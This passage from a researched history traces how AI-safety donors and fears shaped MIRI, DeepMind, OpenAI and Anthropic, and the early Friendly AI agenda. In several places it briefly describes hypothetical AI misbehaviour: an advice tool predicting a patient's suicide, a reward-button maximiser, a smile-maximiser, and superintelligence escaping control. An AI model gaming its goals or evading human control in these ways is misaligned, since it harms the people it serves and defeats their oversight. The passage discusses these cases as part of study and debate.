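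Tallinn said he knew little of the institute's research and valued it mainly for having pointed out the problem. He wanted it to build tools, such as "tripwires" that would shut an AI down if it behaved unexpectedly. Karnofsky answered that this was like trying to design Facebook before the internet existed. Dario Amodei, who was also on the call and later co-founded Anthropic, doubted that the words "friendly" and "unfriendly" would apply to whatever people eventually built. He also suggested that trying to prevent the supposed danger might bring it about.

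Tallinn responded to such doubts by arguing that the world needed many more safety-minded groups, and he spread his money accordingly. The groups he backed include the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge and the Future of Life Institute in Massachusetts, both of which he co-founded, as well as MIRI and Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute (Fortune, 2020). He now gives largely through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. One round of his grants included $480,000 for a laboratory at the Australian National University and $518,000 for the Foundation for American Innovation, a technology policy think tank.

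Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million in January 2015. Fortune reported that Bostrom's writing on superintelligent machines had influenced him. The institute, not Musk, chose the researchers. It held a competition and awarded about $7 million to 37 projects, most of them led by university researchers. The largest grant paid for a centre on AI policy under Bostrom. The money reached people whom Thiel's gifts had not, because professors who would not have joined the Singularity Institute could apply for an ordinary research grant.

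### Karnofsky's refusal in 2012

The donor who came to matter most initially rejected the Singularity Institute. GiveWell looked for charities that could prove their results, and its readers kept asking about the institute. In June 2010 GiveWell (2010) published Karnofsky's verdict that the institute was not a strong opportunity to do good. In May 2012 he explained his reasons at length in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute*, which he posted on LessWrong, a forum closely tied to the institute. Karnofsky accepted that a superhuman AI might be possible and that reducing the risk of human extinction was a promising cause, but he objected to the institute's plan on three main grounds.

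Karnofsky's first objection was that a "Friendly" AI would be extremely dangerous. He put the chance of catastrophe above 90% even if the institute built an all-powerful machine with a goal it had proved safe, and a hundred of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked the proof. The programmers might have formalised their values wrongly, correctly formalised values that turn out to be disastrous, or given the machine a faulty model of the world. He borrowed a comparison with cryptography, where experts have repeatedly proved a system secure and then found that the proof, or its definition of security, was wrong. He also argued that complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them along the way, and this plan allowed no test before the machine was switched on.

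Karnofsky then argued that the institute had ignored a safer design, which he called a tool. Google Maps, for example, scores possible routes and shows the best one, and the user decides whether to drive it. A tool and what he called an agent both calculate which action would best achieve a goal, but the tool only displays the result, while the agent carries out the action. If programmers can separate the calculation from the action, as they can in most software, they can leave out the action. A very capable tool could also help people work out how to make an agent safe.

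The third objection was that the institute's work would matter only if several conditions held. AI would have to arrive in a sudden jump, take the form of an agent with an explicit goal, and do so before lesser AI tools had changed the world so much that earlier theories were useless. Karnofsky thought it more than 90% likely that the institute's distinction between Friendly and Unfriendly goals would turn out to be meaningless, irrelevant or unimportant.

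Karnofsky also complained that the institute had few publications and few impressive supporters, and that its staff seemed to believe they reasoned better than other people without much to show for it. He also cited the theft of $118,803 in 2009, more than a fifth of the institute's $541,080 budget that year. He concluded that withholding money would probably serve the institute's own mission better than giving it.

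Many supporters had told him that even a tiny chance of success justified a donation, because so much was at stake. Bostrom had estimated that an existential catastrophe would be equivalent to losing more than 10^16 lives. By that estimate, a donation with a one-in-a-trillion chance of preventing the catastrophe would save more than 10,000 lives on average. Critics call this reasoning "Pascal's mugging", because anyone could use it to justify a demand for money by claiming that enough lives are at stake.

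Karnofsky had answered the argument from tiny probabilities on GiveWell's blog in 2011 by treating huge estimates of good done per dollar as unreliable measurements. Suppose the good that charities do per dollar is normally distributed around the average, with a standard deviation of 1 unit. Someone estimates that one charity does 100 units more than average, but the estimate has a normally distributed error, with a standard error of 100. The best guess after combining the two is the estimate multiplied by 1²/(1² + 100²), or about 0.01 units above average. If the estimate and its standard error were both 1,000, the best guess would be about 0.001. A donor should therefore give less weight to a claim as it becomes more extravagant and less precise. This works if extreme outcomes are as rare as a normal distribution implies, which is disputable for extinction risks. The institute's leaders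 also rejected this argument, and said that the chance of an AI catastrophe was substantial.

### The institute's replies

Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's executive director, agreed that the institute had been badly run, that its arguments were often vague and that its staff had overestimated their own rationality. Two former employees had taken the money, and the institute had obtained judgments ordering them to repay it but had recovered only several thousand dollars so far. He said the institute had produced little research because it lacked funds. A serious research team would need at least a few million dollars a year, so the institute had concentrated on attracting supporters through LessWrong and the Summits.

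He answered the first objection by agreeing that building a Friendly AI was very hard, but said that not trying would be worse. He also denied that the case for the work depended on a fast takeoff. He argued that if machines will eventually do most tasks but won't necessarily do what people want, somebody ought to study how to change that.

Yudkowsky disputed the argument about tools. He argued that a program that recommends plans has too many possible plans to check them all, just as a route planner can't check every route. What it finds will depend on how it searches and on how it defines a good recommendation. He used an example from a LessWrong commenter, in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to be rid of a disease. The program replies, truthfully, that he will soon die of it, because it has predicted that he will then kill himself, which gets rid of the disease at no cost. Requiring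 the advice to be understandable adds another criterion, which the program may also meet in an unwanted way. He concluded that designing a tool would take much the same expertise as designing an agent.

He also disputed the claim that software mostly gives advice. A computer reallocates its memory without the user's approval, a car's stability control acts without the driver's consent, and trading programs place orders faster than anyone could approve them. Muehlhauser added that even if six teams prudently built tools, a seventh could build an agent because agents are more useful.

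Tallinn had already pointed out to Karnofsky in 2011 that a trivial "master" program could turn a question-answering machine into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do next and carrying out the answers. Companies now build AI agents in much the same way, by running a language model in a loop and giving it the means to act. Karnofsky was right that a system could answer questions without pursuing goals of its own, but he underestimated how readily people would connect such a system to the outside world.

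### What changed his mind

Karnofsky refused in 2012 partly because he assumed that any important subject has a community of qualified people, and that if computer scientists did not endorse the institute's arguments, they probably had strong objections they hadn't bothered to write down. In Open Philanthropy's 2016 document *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, he described how he lost confidence in these assumptions.

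Karnofsky moved to San Francisco in 2013 and got to know more people who worked on AI. Their colleagues seemed mostly uninterested in the risks, or afraid of looking unserious, but did not seem to have concrete reasons for dismissing them. In 2014 Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book about how superintelligent machines might arise and escape control. Karnofsky had skimmed it before publication and thought it made the institute's arguments more carefully than the institute had, so he expected AI researchers to ignore or attack it, but it drew a good deal of praise. Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher at Berkeley, agreed that giving machines the right values was a problem. Karnofsky found the published criticisms weak, and none of the AI researchers he read used his own argument about tools.

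He left the Future of Life Institute's January 2015 conference in Puerto Rico persuaded that the strong hidden objections did not exist. He thought the open letter that followed was worded too broadly to count as an endorsement of Bostrom's book. But he concluded that no established field had the relevant expertise, and that nobody had clearly thought harder about the matter than Bostrom and some of MIRI's staff.

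Technical developments also weakened Karnofsky's case for tools. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions bring rewards, and he came to think that this might make agents easier to build than tools. He had counted on being able to see how a program reached its answers, but deep learning, which trains large networks of simple units on data, made that hard. He had also come to expect powerful AI sooner, and to think better of effective altruists and of MIRI's management.

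Much of Karnofsky's change of mind was about other people, and he named the reception of the book and the conference as the most important factor. Learning that experts had no good rebuttal removed a reason for doubt, but it did not show that the danger was large. Researchers who think a question is premature seldom write careful papers against it, so the lack of strong published criticism is only weak evidence of danger. The technical points bear more directly on the risk, and they have held up well.

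### From one man's judgement to a field's budget

By then Karnofsky's judgement guided far more money. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna, had promised to give away most of their fortune. Their foundation, Good Ventures, worked with GiveWell on a project that became Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Moskovitz and Tuna supplied the money, but Open Philanthropy deliberately gave a few people, including Karnofsky, great influence over the choice of causes and grants. Karnofsky compared this to a venture capital firm, where a change in the leaders' view of the world can change the whole investment strategy.

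In 2015 Open Philanthropy added money to the competition Musk had funded. The following year Karnofsky's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* made AI risk a major priority for the organisation. He judged it by the organisation's three criteria for a cause: how much is at stake, how little others are doing, and whether more work would help. He had worried that Musk's gift and the new publicity meant the field no longer needed him, but concluded it still did.

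After Karnofsky changed his mind, Open Philanthropy at first gave MIRI relatively little. In 2016 it granted MIRI $500,000 despite "strong reservations" about its research. At about the same time it gave roughly $5.5 million to a new centre under Russell at Berkeley. MIRI (2016) still expected its grant, together with $300,000 from the donor Blake Borgeson, to help double its research team again.

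Open Philanthropy then gave MIRI larger grants of $3.75 million in 2017, $2,652,500 over two years in 2019 and $7.7 million over two years in 2020. These were for general support, so MIRI could choose its own research. Open Philanthropy also lists a separate $150,000 grant for a programme to retrain people for AI safety work. A committee investigated the 2019 grant, according to Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2019).

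MIRI's two donor lists show what happened next.

| Donor | Total by November 2021 | Total by April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | $14,758,050 | $15,925,143 |
| Vitalik Buterin | $5,411,216 | $5,411,216 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | not listed | $3,372,000 |
| Jaan Tallinn | $1,085,447 | $1,631,447 |
| Thiel Foundation | $1,627,000 | $1,627,000 |
| Alameda Research | $113,226 | $132,226 |

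Open Philanthropy gave MIRI nearly $15 million over five years, then less than $1.2 million over the next four years and more. MIRI has had 4,813 contributors, and the gifts on its 2026 list add up to about $40 million. As a rough measure of MIRI's dependence on large donors, Open Philanthropy gave 40% of that total, and the five largest donors together gave 70%.

The true concentration is probably higher, because the list leaves out people who wanted to stay anonymous. MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* lists its largest contributors without giving amounts, and the first is an unnamed investor in the cryptocurrency Ethereum who gave in 2018 and 2021. The contributors whose totals are public appear in order from largest to smallest, so this investor may well have given more than Open Philanthropy. MIRI is only one organisation, and an unusual one, but it has the longest public record in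 the field, and a few people supplied most of its money at every stage of that record.

### Cryptocurrency and the fall of FTX

Buterin, who co-founded Ethereum, made his largest gift to the Future of Life Institute. In 2021 he gave it about $665 million in cryptocurrency, more than sixty times what Musk had given, and that July the institute announced a $25 million grant programme with his support. MIRI's other large donors include two more anonymous Ethereum investors, one in 2017 and one in 2026, and Jed McCaleb, who developed the Ripple and Stellar currencies and gave $773,137. These fortunes grew within a few years and could shrink as quickly, and they belonged to programmers, some of whom already read LessWrong.

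Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, had given modest sums to MIRI through his trading firm, Alameda Research. In February 2022 his foundation launched the Future Fund, which planned to give at least $100 million, and possibly as much as $1 billion, in its first year to AI safety, pandemic prevention and other longtermist causes. The fund was unusually explicit about its beliefs. In September 2022 it estimated that if people developed AGI by 2070, there was a 15% chance of an existential catastrophe from losing control of it. It offered prizes of up to $1.5 million for arguments that would substantially change its estimates.

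The fund never judged the entries. Its whole team resigned on 10 November 2022, as customers tried to withdraw money that FTX did not have, and warned that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its grants. FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day, and a jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud. Some grantees had hired staff or left jobs because of grants they would now not receive. Those who had already received money risked having to give it back, because a bankrupt company's lawyers can try to recover earlier payments for its creditors. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit in Berkeley, decided to return $1.25 million.

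The loss also affected people who had never applied to the fund. Applicants who had lost one major donor turned to the other, Open Philanthropy, which therefore paused most new longtermist commitments while it decided how much to raise its standards. A field with many independent funders could have absorbed the loss more easily.

### Governments and the wealth of AI companies

Governments have since become a second source of money. In 2023 Britain committed an initial £100 million to the task force that became its AI Security Institute, about three times the total of all donations on MIRI's donor list. The United States set up a smaller institute. Officials can support this work without believing in an intelligence explosion, because they also want to know whether a model can help someone make a weapon or break into a computer network. AI companies also employ many safety researchers, but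 seldom publish what they spend on them.

The largest potential donors now owe their wealth to AI. When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation received a stake of roughly 26% in the company, then worth about $130 billion. The foundation promised $25 billion for health research and making society more resilient to AI. Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, and its employees have pledged shares too. Most of this money has yet to be given, and only part of it will go to AI safety.

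Many of the people involved have known one another for years. Coefficient Giving's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* records that Amodei, the sceptic on the 2011 phone call, was already a science adviser to Open Philanthropy when he and Karnofsky met MIRI in 2013. He went on to run Anthropic, Tallinn invested in it, and Karnofsky joined its staff in 2025. Donors who understand the technology and fear it may choose better projects than a government department would. But they also get richer when the companies succeed, and a researcher who concludes that those companies should stop will need funding from someone else.

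## How hope and fear about superintelligence helped found the AI companies

Thiel, Tallinn, Musk and Moskovitz all gave money to people who worried about superintelligence and put money into companies that meant to build it. Both decisions can follow from believing that superintelligence is coming soon and that whoever builds it first will shape everything afterwards. Hopeful people who believe this want superintelligence early for its benefits. Frightened people may also want to build it because, if nobody can stop it, they think careful people should build it before careless ones do.

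Some arithmetic shows what the frightened person has to assume. Let *q* be the chance that things go well if an existing company builds the first superintelligence, and *p* the chance if a newcomer does. The newcomer wins the race with probability *w*, but the extra competition leaves everyone less time for safety, which lowers both chances by *d*. Without the newcomer, the chance of a good outcome is *q*. With the newcomer, it is

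*w*(*p* − *d*) + (1 − *w*)(*q* − *d*) = *q* + *w*(*p* − *q*) − *d*.

Starting the company therefore helps only if *w*(*p* − *q*) is larger than *d*. Suppose the newcomer has an 80% chance of getting it right, the existing company has a 60% chance, and the newcomer has a one in four chance of winning. The gain is 0.25 × 0.2, or 5 percentage points. If the added competition lowers the odds of a good outcome by more than that, the world would have been safer without the new company. Founders are likely to overestimate *p* − *q*. Two rivals can each believe that the other is more careless, but at least one of them is wrong. Anyone who thinks AI will arrive on the same schedule whatever they do will also set *d* to zero.

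Motives may be less lofty than this. The journalist Cade Metz, quoted in Wharton's *The People Behind the Machines*, agrees that such people think they alone can build AI safely, but sees ambition, ego and the desire for influence beneath that belief. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares describe a hypothetical engineer in *Making Sense of the Death Race*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He expects everyone to die and thinks his own work hardly changes the odds, and meanwhile he enjoys the money and the respect of important people.

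### DeepMind

Shane Legg knew singularity enthusiasts long before he co-founded DeepMind. He had worked in New York for Ben Goertzel's AI company, Webmind, and around 2001 he read Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. In *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he came away believing that computing power and the world's supply of data would both grow exponentially for decades. Methods that could use more of both would become increasingly valuable, so people would probably find them, and better methods would attract more investment in computers and data. Like Kurzweil, Legg argued from trends, but he also shared Yudkowsky's fear. In a 2011 interview for LessWrong, he called AI his number one risk for the century.

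Legg met Demis Hassabis, a former chess prodigy and game designer, at University College London, and they founded DeepMind in 2010 with Hassabis's friend Mustafa Suleyman. They needed an investor who would take artificial general intelligence seriously. Hodson reports in *DeepMind and Google* that Hassabis spent a year trying to get invited to speak at that summer's Singularity Summit because he wanted one minute with Thiel. A *Book Review* of *The Infinity Machine*, Sebastian Mallaby's history of the company, gives Legg and Yudkowsky more of the credit. In that account, Legg took Hassabis to the Summit and introduced him to Yudkowsky, who introduced them both to Thiel. Keach Hagey also credits Yudkowsky with the introduction to Thiel in her biography of Sam Altman, *The Optimist* (2025), which was excerpted in *WIRED*.

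Thiel supplied £1.4 million of the £2 million that DeepMind raised. Hodson recalls that Thiel had told the previous year's Summit his biggest fear was that the singularity would take too long. DeepMind's largest early investor therefore hoped for the singularity, though the man who made the introduction feared it. According to another *Book review* of Mallaby's history, Thiel liked the investment partly because it was contrarian, and by late 2012 he declined to invest more because DeepMind had become too expensive and too mainstream.

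Tallinn's fund invested in DeepMind's second and third rounds, but not its first, and ended up with about 1% of the company. Writers often name him beside Thiel as though the two had launched DeepMind together, an impression Tallinn has publicly corrected.

Musk invested in DeepMind out of fear. *The control key* (2023), an extract in *TIME* from Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk, describes Hassabis visiting Musk's rocket factory in 2012. Musk said he wanted to reach Mars so that human consciousness would survive a war or an asteroid strike on Earth. Hassabis told him to add AI to his list of threats. Musk then put $5 million into DeepMind, mainly to monitor the company.

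Google bought DeepMind in January 2014 for $600 million, and early investors made a 5,000% return. Hassabis wanted Google's computers and money without giving up control of the technology. Hodson's sources told him the companies signed an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, which gave control of any future AGI to an ethics board that included DeepMind's three founders. But Google owned the company and covered its losses. In 2021 Google ended years of talks about giving DeepMind more independence, and in 2023 it merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory.

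Legg was open with recruits about the danger. He told TIME that he often talked to job applicants about how soon AGI might come and what it might do, to see how they reacted. Lila Ibrahim, DeepMind's chief operating officer, said these conversations made her worry about her children's future, but she took the job.

### OpenAI

The sale to Google frightened Musk, who had tried to put together a rival bid. He had been close to Larry Page, Google's co-founder, until they quarrelled over AI at one of Musk's birthday parties. Page thought that intelligent machines might simply be the next stage of evolution, and called Musk a "speciesist" for favouring humans. Isaacson dates the party to 2013 and *The New York Times* to 2015, though the two men may have argued more than once. Altman had already proposed a new laboratory to Musk by the summer of 2015, so a quarrel that July could not have prompted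 the proposal.

Musk recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence* to his followers in the summer of 2014, warning that AI might be more dangerous than nuclear weapons. Altman, who then ran the start-up funder Y Combinator, recommended it too. In a blog post of February 2015 he called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and in a second post he asked governments to regulate it. He thanked three people who knew the case for AI risk well for reading drafts: Dario Amodei, Karnofsky and Luke Muehlhauser, who was the Singularity Institute's director at the time of Karnofsky's critique.

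The Future of Life Institute's meeting in Puerto Rico that January brought many of the others together. Musk, Hassabis, Legg and Ilya Sutskever, then a researcher at Google, attended with Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Vinge. The guest list shows only that future founders of OpenAI met founders of DeepMind among people who thought superintelligence might be catastrophic.

Musk's later lawsuit against OpenAI made public some of the emails that followed. In May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that he thought it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that it would therefore be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a Manhattan Project for AI that would belong to the world through some kind of nonprofit. In June he proposed building the first general AI and using it to empower individuals, with safety as a central requirement, and Musk agreed.

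This is the frightened person's argument almost word for word, with *d* left out. But Altman was also writing to a rich man whose fears he knew. Kirkus Reviews, summarising Hagey's biography *The Optimist*, says it portrays Altman as a promoter and evangelist who does not write code himself. The legal scholar Tim Wu, quoted on W. W. Norton's page for the book, thinks Altman turned Musk's "paranoia into enormous sums of money" while slowly making OpenAI his own. Musk's fear helped fund the laboratory, whether Altman's own warnings were sincere or careful positioning. He had published them three months before he approached Musk, which is consistent with either explanation.

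OpenAI opened in December 2015 as a nonprofit, with Altman and Musk as co-chairs and pledges of $1 billion from Musk, Thiel and others. Its founders promised to share their research, but they soon had doubts. In January 2016, after Musk forwarded an essay by the rationalist blogger Scott Alexander, Sutskever argued that if a fast takeoff happened and safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything would help someone unscrupulous. He concluded that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI, and Musk replied "Yup".

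The founders also began to fear one another. In September 2017, Sutskever and another co-founder, Greg Brockman, reminded Musk that they had started OpenAI partly because Hassabis might create an "AGI dictatorship", and objected that Musk's terms would let him become a dictator too. According to International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026), Musk proposed in early 2018 to take control of OpenAI through a majority stake or merge it into Tesla. His co-founders refused, and he left the board after giving $38 million.

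In its April 2018 charter, OpenAI tried to provide a way out of the race to build AGI. It promised that if another careful, well-intentioned project came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and help it. The promise left OpenAI to judge which projects were careful. Its leaders had also concluded that they would need billions of dollars for computers, more than donors would give, so they set up a for-profit arm in 2019, and Microsoft invested $1 billion.

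Musk sued in 2024 and accused Altman and Brockman of stealing a charity. OpenAI's *Notice of Motion and Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025) asked the judge to dismiss claims including fraud and breach of charitable trust without a trial, but the case reached a jury. *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) reports that nine jurors in Oakland heard three weeks of testimony and rejected his claims on 18 May 2026 after about two hours of deliberation. They found that he had sued too late, so they did not decide whether OpenAI's founders had betrayed its mission. The judge adopted their advisory verdict and said that a substantial amount of evidence supported it (Fortune, 2026). Musk called the verdict a "calendar technicality" and promised to appeal (The Decoder, 2026).

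### What the founders hoped to become

Altman's essay *The Merge* (2017) belongs to the tradition of Kurzweil and the Extropians. He wrote that humans would be the first species to design their own descendants. They could either serve as a "biological bootloader for digital intelligence" and then fade away, or find a way to merge with it. He thought that two species that both wanted to dominate would come into conflict, so humans and machines should be on one team. In 2016 he had told *The New Yorker* that he would love the most extreme kind of merge, uploading brains to the cloud. In 2018 he joined the waiting list of Nectome, a start-up that hoped to preserve brains well enough for somebody to digitise them later.

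Truthdig's *Sam Altman's Dangerous Singularity Delusions* quotes these remarks and concludes that Altman wants humanity to go extinct, because digital people would be a different species. Altman's essay doesn't go that far. He allowed that a merge might mean electrodes in the brain or just a close friendship with a chatbot, and he thought it had already begun with phones and social media. Truthdig dismisses the milder versions. Its fairer objection is that Altman says "we", when most people have never asked to merge with anything and might have no say in whether it happens.

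Others in the industry share parts of this hope. Musk started Neuralink in 2016 to connect brains to computers, partly so that people could keep up with AI. *Unravelling the infinite mysteries of physics* (Knowles, 2026) describes Hassabis as hoping for a machine that would fill a place in the cosmos once reserved for God. Amodei dislikes such religious language, but in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* he suggested that powerful AI might fit a century of biological progress into five to ten years and double the human lifespan. The Extropians wanted much the same things from superintelligence. Hopes this large make delay seem like a great loss, even to people who fear the technology.

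### Anthropic

Anthropic's founders quit OpenAI and formed the company in 2021 (Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*). They included Dario Amodei, who had led OpenAI's research; his sister Daniela; and Christopher Olah. Dario Amodei has said that he and his colleagues had their own idea of how to build AI carefully and saw little use in arguing for it inside someone else's company. He has denied that OpenAI's deal with Microsoft caused the split, an explanation outsiders often give.

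Anthropic's early money came largely from people who took the danger seriously. Tallinn led a first round of $124 million, in which Moskovitz also invested. Bankman-Fried led the second round of $580 million, with about $500 million coming from FTX. After FTX collapsed, its Anthropic shares became one of its best assets, and its bankruptcy administrators sold them for about $1.3 billion. By then Amazon and Google had promised Anthropic billions more.

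Winning was only part of the founders' case for the company. They also argued that researchers need to work with the most capable models to learn how to make them safe, and that a careful company at the front could set standards that others would feel pressed to follow. In the arithmetic above, this would raise *q*, the chance that a rival gets it right. There is some evidence for the second argument. Anthropic published a policy in September 2023 that tied stronger safeguards to more dangerous capabilities, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind later published similar ones. Legg told Patel that DeepMind had been thinking along the same lines but found it hard to write down anything concrete.

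Anthropic had a working version of its model Claude in the summer of 2022 but held it back, partly for fear of setting off a race to build chatbots. OpenAI set off that race anyway when it released ChatGPT in November. Tallinn has said that it is good to have a company focused on safety, but that Anthropic is also a case of proliferation.

### Did AI safety speed up the race?

Gregory charges in *How Fear Fueled the Race to Build Artificial Intelligence* that the people most worried about safety became the ones accelerating towards AGI. Altman had said something similar in February 2023, though partly as praise, when he wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". He said Yudkowsky had got many in the field interested in AGI, helped DeepMind get funded when hardly anyone took AGI seriously, and been critical in the decision to start OpenAI.

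Altman was teasing a man who wanted his company to stop, and he could not know who had done the most to speed up AI. But he can say first-hand why he started OpenAI. The chain of events also supports him. Yudkowsky's introduction helped DeepMind find its investor, Google's purchase of DeepMind alarmed Musk and Altman enough that they started OpenAI, and a dispute about safety inside OpenAI led to the founding of Anthropic. If each company was founded in response to the one before, then without DeepMind the others might have started later or not at all.

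Safety research also contributed to the products. In 2017 Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher at OpenAI, worked with Amodei, Legg and others on a way to train programs from human judgements. The researchers wanted to give machines goals that nobody could write down as a formula. People compared two examples of a program's behaviour, a second program learned to predict which one they would prefer, and the first program was rewarded for behaviour that the second scored highly. OpenAI later used the method to turn a language model, which only continues a text, into ChatGPT, which follows instructions. Christiano has argued that this sped up AI only modestly, because companies would soon have found another way to make their models useful.

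Much of the technology had little to do with the singularity. In 2012 Geoffrey Hinton and two students at the University of Toronto, one of them Sutskever, won the ImageNet image-recognition contest with a neural network trained on two graphics cards made for video games. Companies then bid to hire all three, and according to Wharton's account, Hinton stopped the auction at $44 million because he preferred to work for Google. Facebook opened an AI laboratory the following year under Yann LeCun, who thinks fears of superintelligence are misplaced. In 2017 researchers at Google who were working on translation invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models.

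Legg accepts that DeepMind accelerated AI, but points out that it had no part in the ImageNet result, which drew so much investment into the field. He also says that researchers about to publish often find that someone else has had the same idea. DeepMind has an obvious interest in the conclusion that AI would have advanced without it, but simultaneous discovery is common enough in science to make that plausible.

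The research group Epoch AI has estimated that the computing power used to train the largest models grew at least fourfold a year from 2010 to 2024, while the computing power a dollar buys doubled about every two and a half years. Over five years, fourfold growth multiplies the total by 1,024, but cheaper chips account for a factor of only 4. The remaining factor of 256 came mostly from people's willingness to spend more. Belief in AGI made it easier for OpenAI's researchers, Amodei among them, to make an early and expensive bet that much larger language models would be much better. Google had similar technology at the time but was slow to release it.

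Most likely, large companies would still have built powerful neural networks without the singularity's enthusiasts, but fewer would have aimed openly at general intelligence, and the public race would have started later. The length of the delay can only be guessed, but two or three years seems easier to defend than decades, because the chips, the data and the main inventions came from other sources.

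The safety community's share of the blame also differs between the companies. Thiel backed DeepMind out of impatience, so the charge against AI safety there rests mainly on an introduction and on Legg's own beliefs. The charge is much stronger for OpenAI, where fear of Google was the stated reason for starting, and for Anthropic, where fear motivated the founders, gave the company its purpose and attracted much of its early money. Still, the absence of these people would have changed more than the timing of AI development. Legg recalls that DeepMind's first safety researcher, hired in about 2013, would only do the work part-time because he feared for his career. Laboratories founded by people with no interest in safety might have waited much longer to hire anyone to work on it.

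### Working on what one fears

Hagey reports that in November 2023, shortly before OpenAI's board briefly dismissed Altman, Thiel warned him that Yudkowsky had "programmed" half of the company's staff. By 2026 such employees were voicing their worries publicly. That September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in a post that drew more than 115 million views, accusing both Anthropic and OpenAI, his previous employer, of racing towards self-improving superintelligence. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Coxon thought OpenAI's staff had not grasped the stakes. He wrote that Anthropic's staff had grasped them, but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they trusted no rival to be as responsible.

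Two colleagues who stayed at Anthropic, Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, did not dispute the danger. Hubinger, who leads alignment science, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%, and said the company had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence. Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote in a personal capacity that more senior employees tend to be more worried. He thinks companies keep building because they face commercial pressure and fear less responsible competitors.

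Coxon's departure from Anthropic is some evidence against the suspicion, sometimes voiced by critics, that AI companies talk about extinction to make their products sound powerful. He told Axios, in *Scoop* (2026), that he had left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, though he still owned part of OpenAI. He had been at Anthropic for only four months, and he said he had not seen it compromise safety to keep up with competitors. He worried about what would happen later, since people under pressure to race have to cut corners. He also thought that excessive fear of OpenAI and China sometimes helped his colleagues justify pressing on.

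Coxon was in effect disputing the values that Anthropic's staff give to *q* and *d*. If they exaggerate how reckless their rivals are, they overrate the good they do by staying ahead, and if haste weakens their own oversight, they underrate the harm they do. Hubinger and Marks could answer that a company that stops alone gives up its influence and leaves the race to the others. That answer would be much weaker if the companies slowed down together, because none of them would fall behind. A few days after Coxon left, Amodei proposed that AI companies improve their models more slowly, and Altman and Musk both said they agreed.

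## How singularity assumptions set the research agenda, and which survive

The first AI safety researchers planned for a future in which a slowdown like the one Amodei proposed would have been of little use. They expected the decisive stage of AI development to last weeks or hours, too short for companies to agree on anything. They also expected programmers to design the crucial system by hand, and thought a serious mistake in it might be the last one people ever made. These expectations, which came largely from Good and Vinge, guided researchers' choice of problems for about fifteen years.

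### Friendly AI

In *Creating Friendly AI*, his 2001 document for the Singularity Institute, Yudkowsky explained why he planned for such an extreme case. He thought that while a cautious forecaster assumes AI will improve slowly, a cautious engineer should assume it will improve quickly. Someone estimating a toll bridge's income should allow for half the expected traffic, but its designer should allow for ten times as much, most of it heavy lorries. He also argued that a faulty AI in charge of traffic could endanger a few million people, while a superintelligence could endanger billions. By simple arithmetic, a 0.1% chance of superintelligence therefore deserves as much preparation as a traffic system that is certain to be built. Yudkowsky did not fully accept that arithmetic, but his plan didn't depend on it because he also thought a very fast takeoff was the most likely outcome.

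Four assumptions shaped the research that followed.

| Assumption | What it meant for research |
|---|---|
| Programmers build a "seed" AI, which then rewrites itself | Find a goal system that survives every rewrite |
| Takeoff lasts weeks or hours | Finish the theory before anyone switches the system on |
| The first such AI gains power over everything else | Study the goals of one system before laws, markets or rival AIs |
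| Nobody can undo a fatal mistake | Rely on proofs and error-tolerant designs, since tests come too late |

Yudkowsky was less dogmatic about assuming a single AI than about the other assumptions. His default was one seed AI with nearly absolute physical power, but he listed a single AI among the easy cases for designers, because in a world with millions of different AIs, one unfriendly AI could do severe damage.

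Yudkowsky did not want programmers to give the AI a list of rules, since they would almost certainly get some wrong. He wanted an AI that would correct its makers' mistakes, and he distinguished between an AI that can learn what is good for people and one that wants to learn it. He thought that learning was a problem for all AI research and that only the wanting was specific to Friendly AI. Even his emergency safeguard depended on the AI's good will. According to the Alignment Forum's summary of *Creating Friendly AI*, he proposed a "controlled ascent", in which the programmers ask the AI to postpone its takeoff while they catch up.

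Three years later, Yudkowsky (2004) asked in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* what such an AI should aim for. Suppose Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Someone who knows this and still hands him box A has followed his request without helping him. Yudkowsky wanted the AI to work out what people would wish for if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they would like to be, and to act where those wishes agreed. He admitted that he was still working on the idea, and wrote in the essay that it was already obsolete.

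The essay also gives two examples of how a simpler goal could go wrong. An AI that tries to get a "reward button" pressed might fill the solar system with computer memory recording an ever larger reward. An AI trained to make people smile might fill the solar system with tiny smiling faces. Yudkowsky thought that keeping a goal fixed while an AI rewrote itself was fairly straightforward in theory, and that the hard part was finding any goal framework that would not lead the AI to wipe out humanity.

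He also worried about a race between careful theorists and careless programmers, who could reach a self-improving AI by trial and error. Faster computers would make this easier every year, but he thought more computing power would not help anyone build a Friendly AI. The theorists therefore had to finish first. They did not have to be perfect, because they could tinker with an early version for years and design it to shut down safely if it could make no sense of human wishes. But they had to avoid any error that would stop them from correcting the others.

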